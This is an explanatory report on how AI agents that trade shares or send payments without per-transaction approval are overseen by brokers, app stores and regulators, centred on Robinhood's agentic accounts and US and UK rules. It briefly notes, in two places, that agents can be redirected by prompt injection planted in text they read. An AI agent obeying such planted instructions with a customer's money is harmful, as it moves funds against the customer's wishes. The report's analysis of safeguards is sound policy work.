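# Approval of AI systems that move money without human oversight: app stores, compliance teams and regulators

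## How software moves money without a person's approval, and who could approve it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. In finance, those steps can include ordering shares and making payments. Since spring 2026, retail brokers and crypto exchanges have let customers connect agents to their accounts, and a customer can set one up so that nobody approves individual transactions. No regulator appears to have approved such an agent as a product. Regulators, app stores and financial firms mostly check things other than the agent.

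In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets and registers the firms that trade or advise in them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body supervised by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises financial firms and supervises how they treat their customers. Apple and Google run the app stores and review apps before listing them. An AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model that the agent runs on. The compliance team at a bank or broker checks that the firm's products and conduct meet the law and the regulator's rules.

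### The path of a transaction

Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened its platform in May 2026 to third-party agents, meaning agents that come from neither the broker nor a bank. It publishes enough detail to follow a single order. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, customers pick an AI platform such as ChatGPT or Claude and link it to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. They then log in and open a separate account for the agent. The agent can read balances, positions and order history across all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one. This trading restriction is the first limit on the agent's mandate, the authority a user gives it over particular assets, sums and periods.

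The user then gives the software an instruction. One of Robinhood's examples is to buy $100 of a certain share each time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Another is to search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain.

The model then turns the words into orders. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides a financial agent into four layers: taking in data, reasoning about it, generating a strategy, and execution with control. For the AI supply chain portfolio, the first three layers cover reading the reports, picking the companies and setting the amounts. With a third-party agent, those three layers run on the AI platform, and the broker receives only the resulting requests.

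Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page from June 2026, lists the requests an agent can make. The agent can fetch prices, check whether a share is tradable, simulate an order and get back warnings, place the order in a separate request, and cancel an order that is still open. The warnings go to the agent, so a customer who has told it to proceed without asking may never read them.

The order then follows the ordinary path. The broker's own automated controls check, for example, whether the account holds enough money. Robinhood Financial, a registered broker-dealer, provides the brokerage, and its sister company Robinhood Securities clears the trade. In the United States, cash and shares normally change hands at settlement, one business day after the trade.

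A customer can narrow the instruction before the agent starts, refuse the order at a preview, cancel it before it fills, or disconnect the agent. Once the order fills, the customer can sell the shares at the current price but cannot undo the purchase, even before it settles. An order to buy a heavily traded share at the market price usually fills almost at once, so the preview is in practice a person's last chance to stop it.

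### Trading, paying and sending

How much an agent can do with the money depends on which of three powers it has. An agent with only the power to trade can exchange one asset for another within one customer's account, but it cannot send the balance to a stranger. It can still lose most of the money, and a trade at a bad price transfers value to whoever took the other side, which is a real concern with little-known shares.

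Robinhood provides a separate connection for agents to pay merchants. The agent uses a virtual card linked to the customer's credit card account, and the customer sets spending limits and a monthly cap (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The agent never receives the main card number. The customer's money does go to someone else, but the recipient is a merchant in a card network, and card networks have procedures for disputed purchases.

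The widest power software can have is to send money to any person or address, by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. The recipient may be a fraudster with no merchant account to suspend, and on most blockchains nobody can reverse the transfer.

One agent may come to hold all three powers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, distinguishes "agentic payments" from the broader "agentic finance". In agentic payments, an agent completes a purchase, such as a train ticket from London to Cardiff. In agentic finance, it may also watch savings, manage investments, repay debts and switch providers. A mandate that sets only a total sum would suit such an agent poorly, because £500 held in a share account carries very different risks from £500 sent to an unknown recipient.

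### Approving, supervising and reviewing

Mills ranks AI systems by the role left to the person. At the first level the person is an operator who uses AI as a tool, at the second a collaborator who plans and acts with it, and at the third a consultant who gives guidance while the AI leads. At the fourth level the person is an approver who authorises steps the AI has prepared. At the fifth the person is an observer who watches the results while the AI acts within limits set in advance. For systems that move money, most of the difficulty starts between the fourth and fifth levels.

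The industry calls a person who must approve an action before it takes effect a "human in the loop". Robinhood's products show how much this approval depends on the settings. At launch, customers had to opt into manual approval of card purchases, and Robinhood promised previews of trades "when appropriate" (Robinhood, 2026). In June, Robinhood warned on its help page that an agent could trade without confirmation if the customer had asked it to. By August, its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, offered a review of each trade, with approvals "turned on by default". That is a stronger starting point, particularly for customers who never open the settings, but it does not make approval mandatory.

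People can also approve transactions without properly checking them. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. If a customer taps "approve" on the twentieth trade of the day without reading it, a person has still formally approved the trade.

With supervision, the agent acts first while a person watches and can stop it, usually with a kill switch, a control that stops an automated system from sending further orders or payments. It can't recall those already sent, and someone has to notice the problem in time. Robinhood's customers would depend most on this safeguard, but the broker tells them that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

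Review afterwards is the weakest of the arrangements at preventing faults, because the money has already moved. A customer reads the activity log, or a firm's staff look only at the cases a system has flagged. Either may catch a fault before it repeats, and a good log matters a great deal in a later dispute.

The label "agent" doesn't indicate which of these applies. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents*, a short industry glossary, describes trade execution agents as systems that analyse markets, generate strategies and execute transactions "with varying levels of human oversight". In April 2026, Gong expected that agents would, in the near term, mostly work as supervised co-pilots and as constrained execution tools within human decision processes. The retail launch a month later only partly fits that expectation, because the separate account constrained the agent but customers could already choose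 to let it trade there without being asked.

### What an open instruction changes

Software moved money without approval of each transaction long before AI agents did. A standing order tells a bank to pay a fixed sum to a named payee on set dates, and the bank makes the payments without asking again before each one. A robo-adviser is an investment adviser that uses software to choose and rebalance portfolios. Like other investment advisers, it is a firm paid to advise on securities and has a duty to act in the client's interest. Clients typically give it discretionary authority, which is permission to trade without asking about each trade. Banks and funds also run trading algorithms that send orders far faster than any person could approve them, and the European Union has specific rules for algorithmic trading.

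In each of these cases, though, somebody made the important decision beforehand. The customer chose the payee and amount of the standing order. The robo-adviser, a regulated firm, chose the investment method and is responsible for it. Trading algorithms are the most similar to the new agents, but *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional ones as executing predetermined strategies based on fixed rules. Their owners can test those rules on past data. The paper describes an agentic system as one that adapts its strategy as markets change while pursuing a goal that people have set.

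A general AI model given an open instruction decides for itself which little-known companies to buy, how many, and what counts as the AI supply chain. Mills notes that these models may answer similar questions differently depending on wording, context and settings, and that firms may be unable to show how a result came about. One good test run is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a fixed rule. The agent also reads material written by strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text to make the agent follow their instructions.

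Even a narrow instruction can leave details open. The order to buy $100 of a share after a 2% fall resembles a standing order, and a conventional program could carry it out. But it doesn't specify whether the fall is measured from yesterday's close or today's high, or whether a 5% fall triggers one purchase or two. A programmer has to settle these points in code that someone else can check, whereas a model may settle them without flagging them, and differently from day to day. The breadth of the mandate therefore matters more than whether a product is called "agentic". Mills notes that firms now also apply that term to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy.

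Agents also change how consent works. Mills describes existing rules as assuming that the customer initiates a transaction, the firm authenticates the customer, and the transaction goes through. But an agent may act days or weeks after it is instructed, so the firm has to check that the customer's authority is still valid and covers this particular action. Britain has no standard way for customers to grant such authority across different financial services. It also has no register of agent operators, so a firm may be unable to tell an agent's request from an impersonator's.

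Robinhood's group shows how unsettled the category is. One of its companies is an SEC-registered investment adviser that manages portfolios for customers. The agentic account, by contrast, is "self-directed", and Robinhood tells customers that all investment decisions in it are theirs, even though an agent that picks a whole portfolio does much of what a client would otherwise pay an adviser to do.

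### Four meanings of "approval"

When a company describes a financial product as approved, it may mean any of four things.

The most familiar form of approval is a licence for the firm. Financial regulators mostly license firms and activities rather than models. Mills explains that Britain's regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a financial licence from those that do not, captures regulated activities "regardless of the technology used". FINRA reminds its members that its rules aim to be technology neutral and continue to apply when members use generative AI. The advantage of this approach is that a broker cannot escape its duties by handing work to software. But a licensed broker can also open its platform to agents without a regulator first testing the models that customers will connect.

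The second is regulatory relief for a product or practice. A regulator may grant an exemption from a rule, or no-action relief, which is a statement that it will not pursue a firm for a practice the firm has described. In May 2026, SEC chairman Atkins recalled in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that several years of no-action letters came before the agency gave electronic trading systems more flexible treatment in the late 1990s. Such relief addresses the product more directly than a licence does, but it is still a decision about enforcement. A firm that presents it as proof that its system works is overselling it.

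A third sense of approval is app review, the check that Apple or Google makes before an app or update appears in its store. This review may not cover the agent at all. Robinhood, for example, requires customers to authenticate an outside agent on a desktop device, outside the phone app that the stores reviewed.

That leaves the firm's internal sign-off, where the compliance team decides whether to offer a product and with what limits. At this stage somebody could examine how an agent behaves before customers use it, which is easier when the firm chooses the model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that Robinhood's newer agents let users choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, a short enough list to test. The outside connection, however, accepts any AI platform that supports MCP. No compliance team can test them all, so it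 can only limit what reaches the account.

It is much less clear whether the supplier of an agent needs its own licence. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page from late November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator expects that some agent products may need authorisation at launch and that others may come within its scope as they evolve. A software update could therefore bring a product within the FCA's scope.

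American regulators have left more questions open. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026). Atkins has since raised possible rules on how the definition of a broker-dealer applies to software-based trading interfaces, though in a list mostly about blockchain markets (FindKnowDo, *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*). In June two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC for its views on agents that trade for retail investors. Their questions covered the legal responsibilities of broker-dealers, AI developers and even the agents themselves (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI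 Trading*, 2026). Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer already assumes all risk for trades that an agent executes.

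## App stores: what Apple and Google check before a financial app is listed

Most of Apple's and Google's conditions for apps that handle money concern the company behind the app: what kind of business it is, which licences it holds and whose services it may use. Apple's staff also try out the app, but Apple's finance rules don't include a test of how an AI agent trades or pays.

### How a review works

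A developer sends Apple a finished build, which is a fixed package of code, and a description of what the app does. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the developer must keep the app's servers running during the review and supply a demo account so the reviewer can log in. If legal or security obligations prevent the developer from supplying an account, Apple may accept a demo mode that has all the app's features. Apple also scans each app for malware and reviews updates.

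Apple reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours, according to *App Review*, its guide for developers. More than 40% of unresolved problems come from incomplete submissions, such as apps that crash or still contain placeholder text. In June 2026 Tim Cook put the volume at well over 1,000 submissions an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’*. That is at least 24,000 a day. At this pace a reviewer can confirm that an agent places an order, but can hardly observe how it manages a portfolio during a week of market losses.

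### Who may submit a trading app

Apple's guideline 3.2.1(viii) covers apps for trading, investing and managing money. The financial institution that performs the service "should" submit the app, and the app "must" have the necessary licences and permissions wherever it is available.

Apple's Guideline 5.1.1(ix) applies to apps in highly regulated fields, such as banking, healthcare and gambling, and to any app that needs sensitive user information. Apple wants these apps to come from the legal entity that provides the service, not an individual developer. It added crypto exchanges to the list in November 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

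Both rules fit a bank or a robo-adviser well, because one company provides the service, holds the licence and submits the app. With a third-party agent, the developer's software chooses the shares and a broker executes the orders. Apple doesn't say which of the two is "performing" the service, so the reviewer has to decide.

Apple can ask for more evidence about a medical app than about a financial one. If a medical app has regulatory clearance, the developer should send Apple a link to it. A drug dosage calculator must come from a recognised source, such as the drug's manufacturer or a hospital, or be approved by the US Food and Drug Administration or a foreign equivalent. In those cases the reviewer can rely on somebody who has examined the product, whereas for a trading agent the reviewer can rely only on the firm's licence.

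Apple sometimes regulates financial products directly. Loan apps may not charge more than 36% a year, including fees, or demand full repayment within 60 days. Apple bans apps for binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price, and suggests that their developers consider a web app instead. It could presumably write similar rules for agents, such as a cap on order size or a compulsory confirmation before each trade, but its trading rules contain neither.

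### The crypto rules

Under Apple's Guideline 3.1.5, the developer of a wallet app, which stores cryptocurrency, only has to enrol with Apple as an organisation. An app for trades or transfers on a crypto exchange must use an approved exchange, and the developer may offer the app only where it is licensed to provide an exchange. Apple allows only banks, securities firms and other approved institutions to offer crypto futures, initial coin offerings (public sales of new tokens) and trading in security-like tokens.

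Wallets therefore face the lightest condition, although a wallet can let an agent send money irreversibly. A wallet that sends coins straight to another address uses no exchange, so the exchange licence requirement may not apply. A reviewer could still rely on 5.1.1(ix), which requires the service provider to submit the app in certain fields, including cryptocurrency in general.

### Data, permission and downloaded code

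Under guideline 5.1.2(i), a developer who shares personal data with third-party AI must tell users where the data will go and get their explicit permission first. For a trading agent, the data would include balances, holdings and past orders. A developer can satisfy the rule with a clear consent screen. The rule does not limit what the model may do with the account once the user has agreed.

Guideline 5.2.2 matters more for control of the money. An app that uses another company's service needs permission under that company's terms, and Apple can ask for proof, so a broker can influence whether an app that uses its service is allowed. An agent that logs in with the customer's password and clicks through the broker's website, against the broker's terms, would break the rule even if the customer consented.

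Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 requires apps to be self-contained. They may not download or run code that adds or changes features, which helps keep the app on the user's phone close to the one the reviewer saw. But an AI agent's model usually runs on a remote server, and the phone receives only text, prices and order confirmations. The developer can therefore replace the model without changing the app.

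### Google Play

Google's store had broadly similar conditions at the end of 2025. Its financial services policy required developers to declare their apps' financial features and to follow local law in each country they targeted. Developers of banking, trading and crypto apps had to register as organisations. Google also banned binary options.

Google's crypto policy was more specific than Apple's. From October 2025 it named the licence or registration that exchanges and wallets needed in particular countries. In the United States, a company had to either register with the Treasury's financial crimes unit and obtain state money transmitter licences, or be a chartered bank. In the European Union, it needed authorisation as a crypto-asset service provider. Google said the policy did not cover wallets whose users hold their own keys, so here too a type of app that can send money irreversibly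 was treated more lightly.

Google also barred apps from downloading executable code from outside its store, with an exception for some code that runs in an interpreter, such as JavaScript on a web page. Like Apple's rule, this does not cover a developer who swaps the model on a server, because nothing is downloaded to the phone.

### What Apple announced about AI agents in 2026

Apple's February 2026 guidelines contain no rule written for AI agents. They mention AI by name only in the data-sharing rule, though they also cover chatbots that run outside an app's own build. Apple has since revised the guidelines twice. 9to5Mac reported that the June revision targeted apps that "do not add value". The October revision tightened the rules on intimate imagery and on apps that change after approval.

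Apple has done more on its own assistant, Siri. *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, from autumn 2026, announces a preview in which any app can offer actions for Siri to carry out on request. Apple's examples are checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order. Developers can also teach Siri to combine several actions. Apple plans to accept these apps in its store from the spring, and has promised terms and usage policies but not yet published them. A broker might want to offer share orders through Siri, and those policies would be an obvious place to require a confirmation.

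Apple also warned developers about Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that is meant for backup software and exposes a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history. Apple expects the risks to grow as AI agents become more capable and autonomous, and it will make users take a very explicit step before granting the permission. That should help protect the bank statements and login codes people keep in their mail, but it doesn't limit an agent that already has a customer's authority to trade.

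Apple's published list of October changes includes no changes to the finance rules and does not mention agents. In June, the German-language Apple news site Apfelpatient mentioned in passing that the company was working on opening the App Store to AI agents, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

### Developers' accounts of rejections

Apple corresponds with developers privately and does not publish its review decisions, so outsiders learn about them mostly from developers who are unhappy with the result. These developers' posts give only one side, but three on Apple's developer forum show how the finance rules affect small developers.

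*Are financial/banking aggregators not allowed in the App Store?* (October 2023) is a developer's account of a free app that displayed a customer's investment account as charts. Customers generated an access token on the investment firm's website and pasted it into the app, which could read the account but not trade. Apple had listed the app for over a year when a reviewer rejected a one-line bug fix under guideline 5.1.1(ix) and said the investment firm had to publish the app itself. According to the developer, the firm knew about the app, supported it and had helped with technical questions.

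The rejection fits the rule's wording, since an individual had submitted an app that handled sensitive financial information. It is harder to explain why Apple had accepted the same app for a year. The developer also pointed out that many apps in the store combine balances from several banks and brokers, although their companies may have had agreements or licences that an outsider couldn't see. Apple now invites developers in this position to attach partnership documents or an authorisation, so a letter from the firm might have helped.

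In the crypto case, from November 2024, a developer reported in *Guideline 2.1* that Apple had repeatedly rejected a dashboard that gave paying clients market analysis and alerts. Apple asked for documentary evidence of exchange licences for every country where the app was available, links to government websites showing those licences, and details of any exchanges the app connected to. The developer replied that the app had no trading function and did not connect to any exchange, then appealed, but days later had received no acknowledgement.

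If that description is accurate, Apple asked for the wrong licence. But the developer also called the app a "financial advisory aid" that supported clients' investment decisions, and paid advice can require a separate licence, so the reviewer may still have been right to worry about regulation.

*3.2.1 (viii) App Store Review Guideline* (2022) is a post by a developer who was building an app to move money between a user's accounts, for example from a Wells Fargo bank account to a Robinhood investment account. Before any rejection, the developer asked whether the guideline forbade the app even though a third party would make the transfers, and why Prism Money, which paid bills using customers' login details, was already in the store. The version of the rule quoted in the post has no licensing condition, so Apple appears to have added that later. A developer today could just as reasonably be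 unsure who performs the service.

### What a reviewer cannot check

An app store can look up a licence on a public register and test a fixed build, but it has no comparable way to check how a model on a remote server will behave after the review. The developer may switch to another model, and even an unchanged model can behave differently from run to run or be manipulated by prompt injection. Ten sensible trades in a demo account are therefore poor evidence of how the app will trade once it is listed.

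A recent scandal shows how developers can use a server to hide an app's functions from reviewers. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Many of the apps posed as everyday services such as language lessons. After each download, the app contacted a server that determined whether the user saw the innocent version or one that made explicit AI images of real people. The network had published apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

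Apple responded with guideline 2.5.19, which restates an older ban on hidden features. According to Apple's summary, developers may not add functions after approval that were missing from the version under review. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that the summary and the published rules are not worded identically. Tsai, a Mac software developer, doubts that new wording will help, because reviewers can only punish this kind of deception after it has happened.

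Those developers set out to deceive, and a ban at least gives Apple grounds to remove them. But a trading agent can change without any deception. If an honest developer switches to a newer model that takes larger positions, the customer's risk may double. Yet it is doubtful that this counts as adding a hidden feature, because the app still trades the user's account, as its description promises.

After listing an app, Apple can remove it and close the developer's account, but it cannot reverse a trade. If the agent runs on the developer's server and the broker still accepts its connection, it can keep placing orders after the app is removed, until the customer, the developer or the broker cuts it off.

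### Gatekeeping and its critics

Apple justifies controlling entry mainly as a way to prevent fraud. It says that in the previous year it kept more than 150,000 unsafe apps from reaching customers and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Apple compiled those figures itself, and they cover every kind of app, but the argument is strong for finance because a fake broker needs only a convincing app and a few deposits. Asking for a licence and a link to a government register is a simple way to stop many such schemes and gives a cheated customer a real company to pursue.

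There is also a case for vague rules. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, says in passages Tsai quotes that he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose". Reviewers needed room to judge new kinds of app, and bad actors could have argued their way around precise rules. AI agents are the kind of new app he had in mind, and a reviewer can refuse one without waiting for Apple to write a rule.

But Shoemaker adds the condition that the reviewer must tell the developer what the problem was. He argues that Apple now often fails to do this, even when it closes a developer's whole account. In his time, he says, a separate fraud team handled closures on this ground and acted only on real fraud. Since about the middle of 2026, he has seen App Review close accounts itself, with no apparent oversight. He knows the old system first-hand but judges the current one from outside.

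*My app rejected under Guideline 5.6 for “Developer Code of Conduct”*, a developer's complaint from 2026, fits his description. The developer says Apple alleged hidden features without identifying the feature, screen or behaviour it meant. He or she had been trying to publish the app since 18 August, and had sent Apple a screen recording and filed an appeal. This would be a serious problem for a company with an AI agent. If the reviewer saw the model do something odd once, the company might never reproduce it, and without a description it wouldn't know what to look for.

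Based on the accounts, the complaint that reviews are inconsistent is fair. But more consistent reviews would not make agents safer, because Apple would not learn how an agent trades even if it applied its licensing rules perfectly.

### An invented app

Larkfield is a hypothetical company with six employees and no financial licence. Its iPhone app connects to a customer's account at a US broker, and a model on a rented server picks shares and places orders without requesting approval. The customer pays $10 a month.

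| Apple's guideline | What Larkfield has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.1(viii), trading apps | That it is the institution performing the service and has the licences | Doubtful: Larkfield picks the trades, the broker executes them |
| 5.1.1(ix), regulated fields | That it is the legal entity providing the service | Doubtful: it is a company, but the broker may count as the provider |
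| 5.2.2, other companies' services | That the broker's terms allow the connection | Passes if the broker accepts outside agents |
| 5.1.2(i), third-party AI | Disclosure and the customer's explicit permission | Passes with a consent screen |
| 2.5.2, downloaded code | That the app downloads no code that changes its features | Passes, because the model runs on a server |
| 3.1.5(iii), crypto exchanges | Exchange licences in each country | Irrelevant unless Larkfield adds crypto trading |

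The licence is the main obstacle. Larkfield could argue that the broker performs the service and already has a licence. The reviewer could reply that customers are paying Larkfield to choose their investments, and ask for proof that it is registered as an investment adviser. Because the SEC's position on AI tools is still unsettled, Larkfield may be unable to produce either a licence or proof that it doesn't need one. A reviewer with a day to spend on the app would then be deciding the question in the regulator's place. Judging by the developers' accounts, the reviewer will most likely request documents or reject the app.

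Larkfield could ask the broker to submit the app under the broker's own name, or it could register as an adviser and try again. Suppose it registers and Apple is satisfied. The reviewer opens the demo account, asks the agent to invest $500 cautiously and sees it buy two index funds. Apple lists the app. A month later Larkfield switches to a cheaper model, which interprets "cautiously" differently and puts a third of a customer's savings into one small mining company. Larkfield has no new build to submit, so nobody at Apple reviews the change. Larkfield may well have breached its duties as an adviser, but that would be a matter for the SEC.

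Larkfield could still reach the market after a refusal. It could offer the agent through a website, as Apple suggests for services that don't suit the store. In the European Union and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store, subject to a narrower Apple review called notarisation. Apple marks the guidelines that apply to notarisation. These include the rules on data sharing and downloaded code, but not 3.2.1(viii), the licensing rule most likely to stop Larkfield in the App Store, or the crypto rules in 3.1.5. Financial regulators' own requirements still apply.

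### The route through a general AI assistant

Customers can get much the same function without Larkfield. They install a general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the app of a broker that accepts outside agents. Apple has reviewed each app for its store. They then link the two services, which Robinhood customers do on a desktop computer. The permission belongs to the customer's accounts with the two companies rather than to either phone app.

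If the assistant's phone app can use that link, the customer can tell the assistant to invest $200 a week in promising small companies without asking first. The orders pass from the AI developer's servers to the broker's, and the phone only displays the conversation. The customer has installed nothing new and neither company has updated its app, so nothing has triggered a review. The assistant could even run on the same model that Larkfield was renting.

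Both companies can meet the rules more easily than Larkfield could. The broker is a licensed institution that submitted its own trading app. The assistant's developer submitted a general chat app, which users may never connect to a broker. Guideline 5.2.2 is not an obstacle, because the broker invites the connection. The customer can use a desktop computer to agree to share account data, on a screen that no app reviewer tested.

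Apple's guideline 4.7, which covers chatbots and plug-ins that run outside an app's build, might apply to an AI assistant that trades through a link to a broker. It makes the app's developer responsible for such software and requires the user's explicit consent each time the app shares data with an individual piece of it. If the link counts as a plug-in, the assistant's developer would have to ensure that it complied with all of Apple's guidelines, including those on trading. But it is unclear from the guideline whether a connection between two companies' servers is a plug-in. A reviewer could also read guideline 3.2.1(viii) literally and treat any assistant that trades as an app "used for financial trading". An AI developer might then need a financial licence to offer a chatbot, though Apple seems unlikely to want that.

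Siri may bring part of this route back under review. A broker that wanted Siri to place share orders would have to build that action into its own app and submit the app to Apple, which would also set the terms for Siri. Apple controls neither the model nor the connection when a customer uses an outside assistant. Blocking trades in that assistant's phone app would achieve little, because the customer could give the same instruction in a web browser. The broker receives the order in either case and can refuse it.

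## Robinhood's agentic trading: an outside AI agent on a registered broker's platform

Robinhood has accepted orders from outside AI agents since 27 May 2026. Its broker-dealer holds the account and executes the trades, while an AI company the customer chooses supplies the model that picks them. American securities law places some of its strongest duties towards small investors on whoever recommends a trade or gives advice for pay. With the work split this way, it is unclear who, if anyone, does either.

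### Connecting and funding the agent

A customer needs an ordinary Robinhood investing account in good standing before opening one for an agent. To link the desktop version of Claude, the customer pastes the web address of Robinhood's server into Claude's settings. Robinhood gives similar instructions for ChatGPT, Grok and several coding tools. None of the steps involves a check of the agent.

The agent can trade only in its own account, so a customer who moves in $500 and leaves $40,000 in the main account risks only the $500. The separate account is probably the product's most reliable safeguard, because it works even if the model misunderstands every instruction. In the first version, Robinhood also limited agents to "long" share orders, so an agent could not bet on a falling price.

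Information has no such fence. Once data from the customer's other Robinhood accounts reaches the AI company, that company's terms govern it.

In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised a phone notification after every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button to disconnect it. Customers could put a spending limit on the agent's credit card, but Robinhood announced no equivalent limit on the size or number of share orders, and described nothing that would stop an agent from putting the whole deposit into one company.

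Robinhood also said that if a trade looked wrong, its support staff could review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" and compare it with what the agent did. This comparison would be useful in a dispute, but Robinhood never receives the instruction a customer gives to an outside agent. It is difficult to see how staff could make the comparison unless someone hands over the conversation.

### Options, crypto and an agent inside the app

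*Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Miczulski's article for the comparison site Finder, reports that Robinhood added options soon after the launch and confirmed on 1 July that crypto would be next. An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date. Its buyer can lose the full purchase price within days, so an agent that trades options can lose a deposit much faster than one that doesn't.

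Finder, which earns referral fees from some financial firms, lists the remaining limits in its review. Agents may not combine several options in one order. They also may not transfer, lend or stake crypto (lock it up to earn rewards). The ban on transfers is the most important because it keeps the agent from sending a customer's coins to a stranger.

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside its app without linking an outside service. The customer names the agent, funds a separate account, picks a model and can cap how much the agent trades at a time. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the model choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A planned feature called Loops would let the agent repeat an instruction around the clock, such as looking for opportunities overnight.

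Robinhood turns on trade approvals by default for these in-app agents. Finder reports that approvals were still rolling out for outside agents, and some customers did not have them yet. Customers who connect models that Robinhood has never examined were therefore the last to get this protection. A customer without the setting can tell the agent to ask before each trade, but has to rely on the model to follow that instruction.

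Robinhood also sells extra data from other companies for agents to use, mostly for $5 to $30 a month. One service tracks social media posts about thousands of US stocks. This may help a trader spot a trend early, but a fraudster could also use social media to plant a false story about a small company.

By late September customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts. Robinhood says agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as "transacting", but the tools include price checks and portfolio lookups, so most of the roughly 200 daily uses per account were probably not trades. Finder cites a higher Robinhood count of about 200,000 accounts, with more than $1.6 billion in trading volume. That total averages roughly $8,000 per account, which suggests that many customers were still experimenting.

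### What Robinhood disclaims

Robinhood tells customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". It does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable, and it accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. Customers must watch the account themselves and make sure the agent works as they intended.

Much of this is accurate for an outside agent. Robinhood can't see the model's reasoning and has no say when the AI company replaces the model. But it sees every order, and the SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges, whoever chose them. Robinhood's claim not to monitor agents therefore can't extend to the orders they place.

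Under one clause, Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for an agent's trades. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing in LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), think the clause suggests that the customer is responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation the AI commits. Robinhood may want this, but a private contract cannot determine whom a regulator or prosecutor pursues.

The disclaimers also can't remove any duty Robinhood owes a customer under US securities statutes, because those statutes void contract terms in which a customer waives a firm's compliance with them. The disclaimers are more useful as evidence that a duty never arose, and the word "recommend" matters most for that purpose.

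### Did anybody make a recommendation?

Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) is the SEC's main conduct rule for brokers who serve individuals. Armstrong Teasdale's *SIFMA Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024) explains that it applies when a broker-dealer recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer. It also covers recommendations to open a particular type of account. In each case, the broker must act in the customer's best interest. Reg BI does not apply when a broker only carries out an order the customer thought of, because the broker has not recommended anything.

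Suppose a customer deposits $5,000, connects a general AI assistant and tells it to buy shares in promising small companies without asking for approval. The assistant puts $3,000 into a small drug maker that the customer may never have heard of. The share price then halves, and the customer loses $1,500.

Robinhood never mentioned the drug maker. It provided prices, ran its usual checks and executed the order, as it would have if the customer had typed it in. Robinhood therefore has a strong argument that it did not recommend the transaction itself.

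Robinhood has a weaker case that it isn't recommending a strategy or an account. It suggests that customers have an agent read industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies, and it promotes the account they would need for this. It says the examples are not recommendations. A general advertisement usually isn't one, because it isn't addressed to a particular investor. But if Robinhood sent a customer a message saying that their portfolio would suit an agent, a regulator could reasonably treat it as a recommendation of the account.

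The model chose the drug maker, but Reg BI binds only broker-dealers and the people who work for them. An AI developer falls under it only if its activities make it a broker. The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others, which might describe a company whose software sends thousands of orders a day. But an AI developer typically holds no customer money and earns no commission on trades, and regulators consider both when they decide who is a broker. LexBlog says it is unsettled how the definition applies to firms that license or enable autonomous trading systems.

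### Paid advice and the AI developer

The Investment Advisers Act is the other main source of duties. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's overview, summarizes the Act's definition of an adviser as someone who, for compensation, is in the business of giving advice or analysis about securities. A firm that meets this definition must register with the SEC unless an exemption or exclusion applies. Debevoise concludes that an agent that generates and provides investment advice could trigger registration.

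It is easiest to show that the agent in the example gave advice. It chose a security for one customer and decided how much to buy, which is at least as much as an adviser does.

It is less clear whether the AI company receives compensation for its advice. The customer may pay nothing, or may pay a monthly subscription that also covers recipes and help with spreadsheets. SEC staff have long read "compensation" broadly and do not require a separate charge for advice, so a general subscription could count.

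The developer's best argument is that it isn't in the business of investment advice, because it sells a general tool and most of its users never connect a broker. Larkfield, the invented company whose only product was an app that picked shares, could not make that argument. The result is a little perverse, because a small specialist would have to register while a large AI company whose model made identical trades might not.

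The Act also excludes publishers of newspapers and financial publications, and in 1985 the Supreme Court extended that protection to newsletters whose advice is impersonal. This exclusion looks like a poor fit for the developer of an AI agent that reads a customer's balances and trades in the customer's account, because that service is hardly impersonal.

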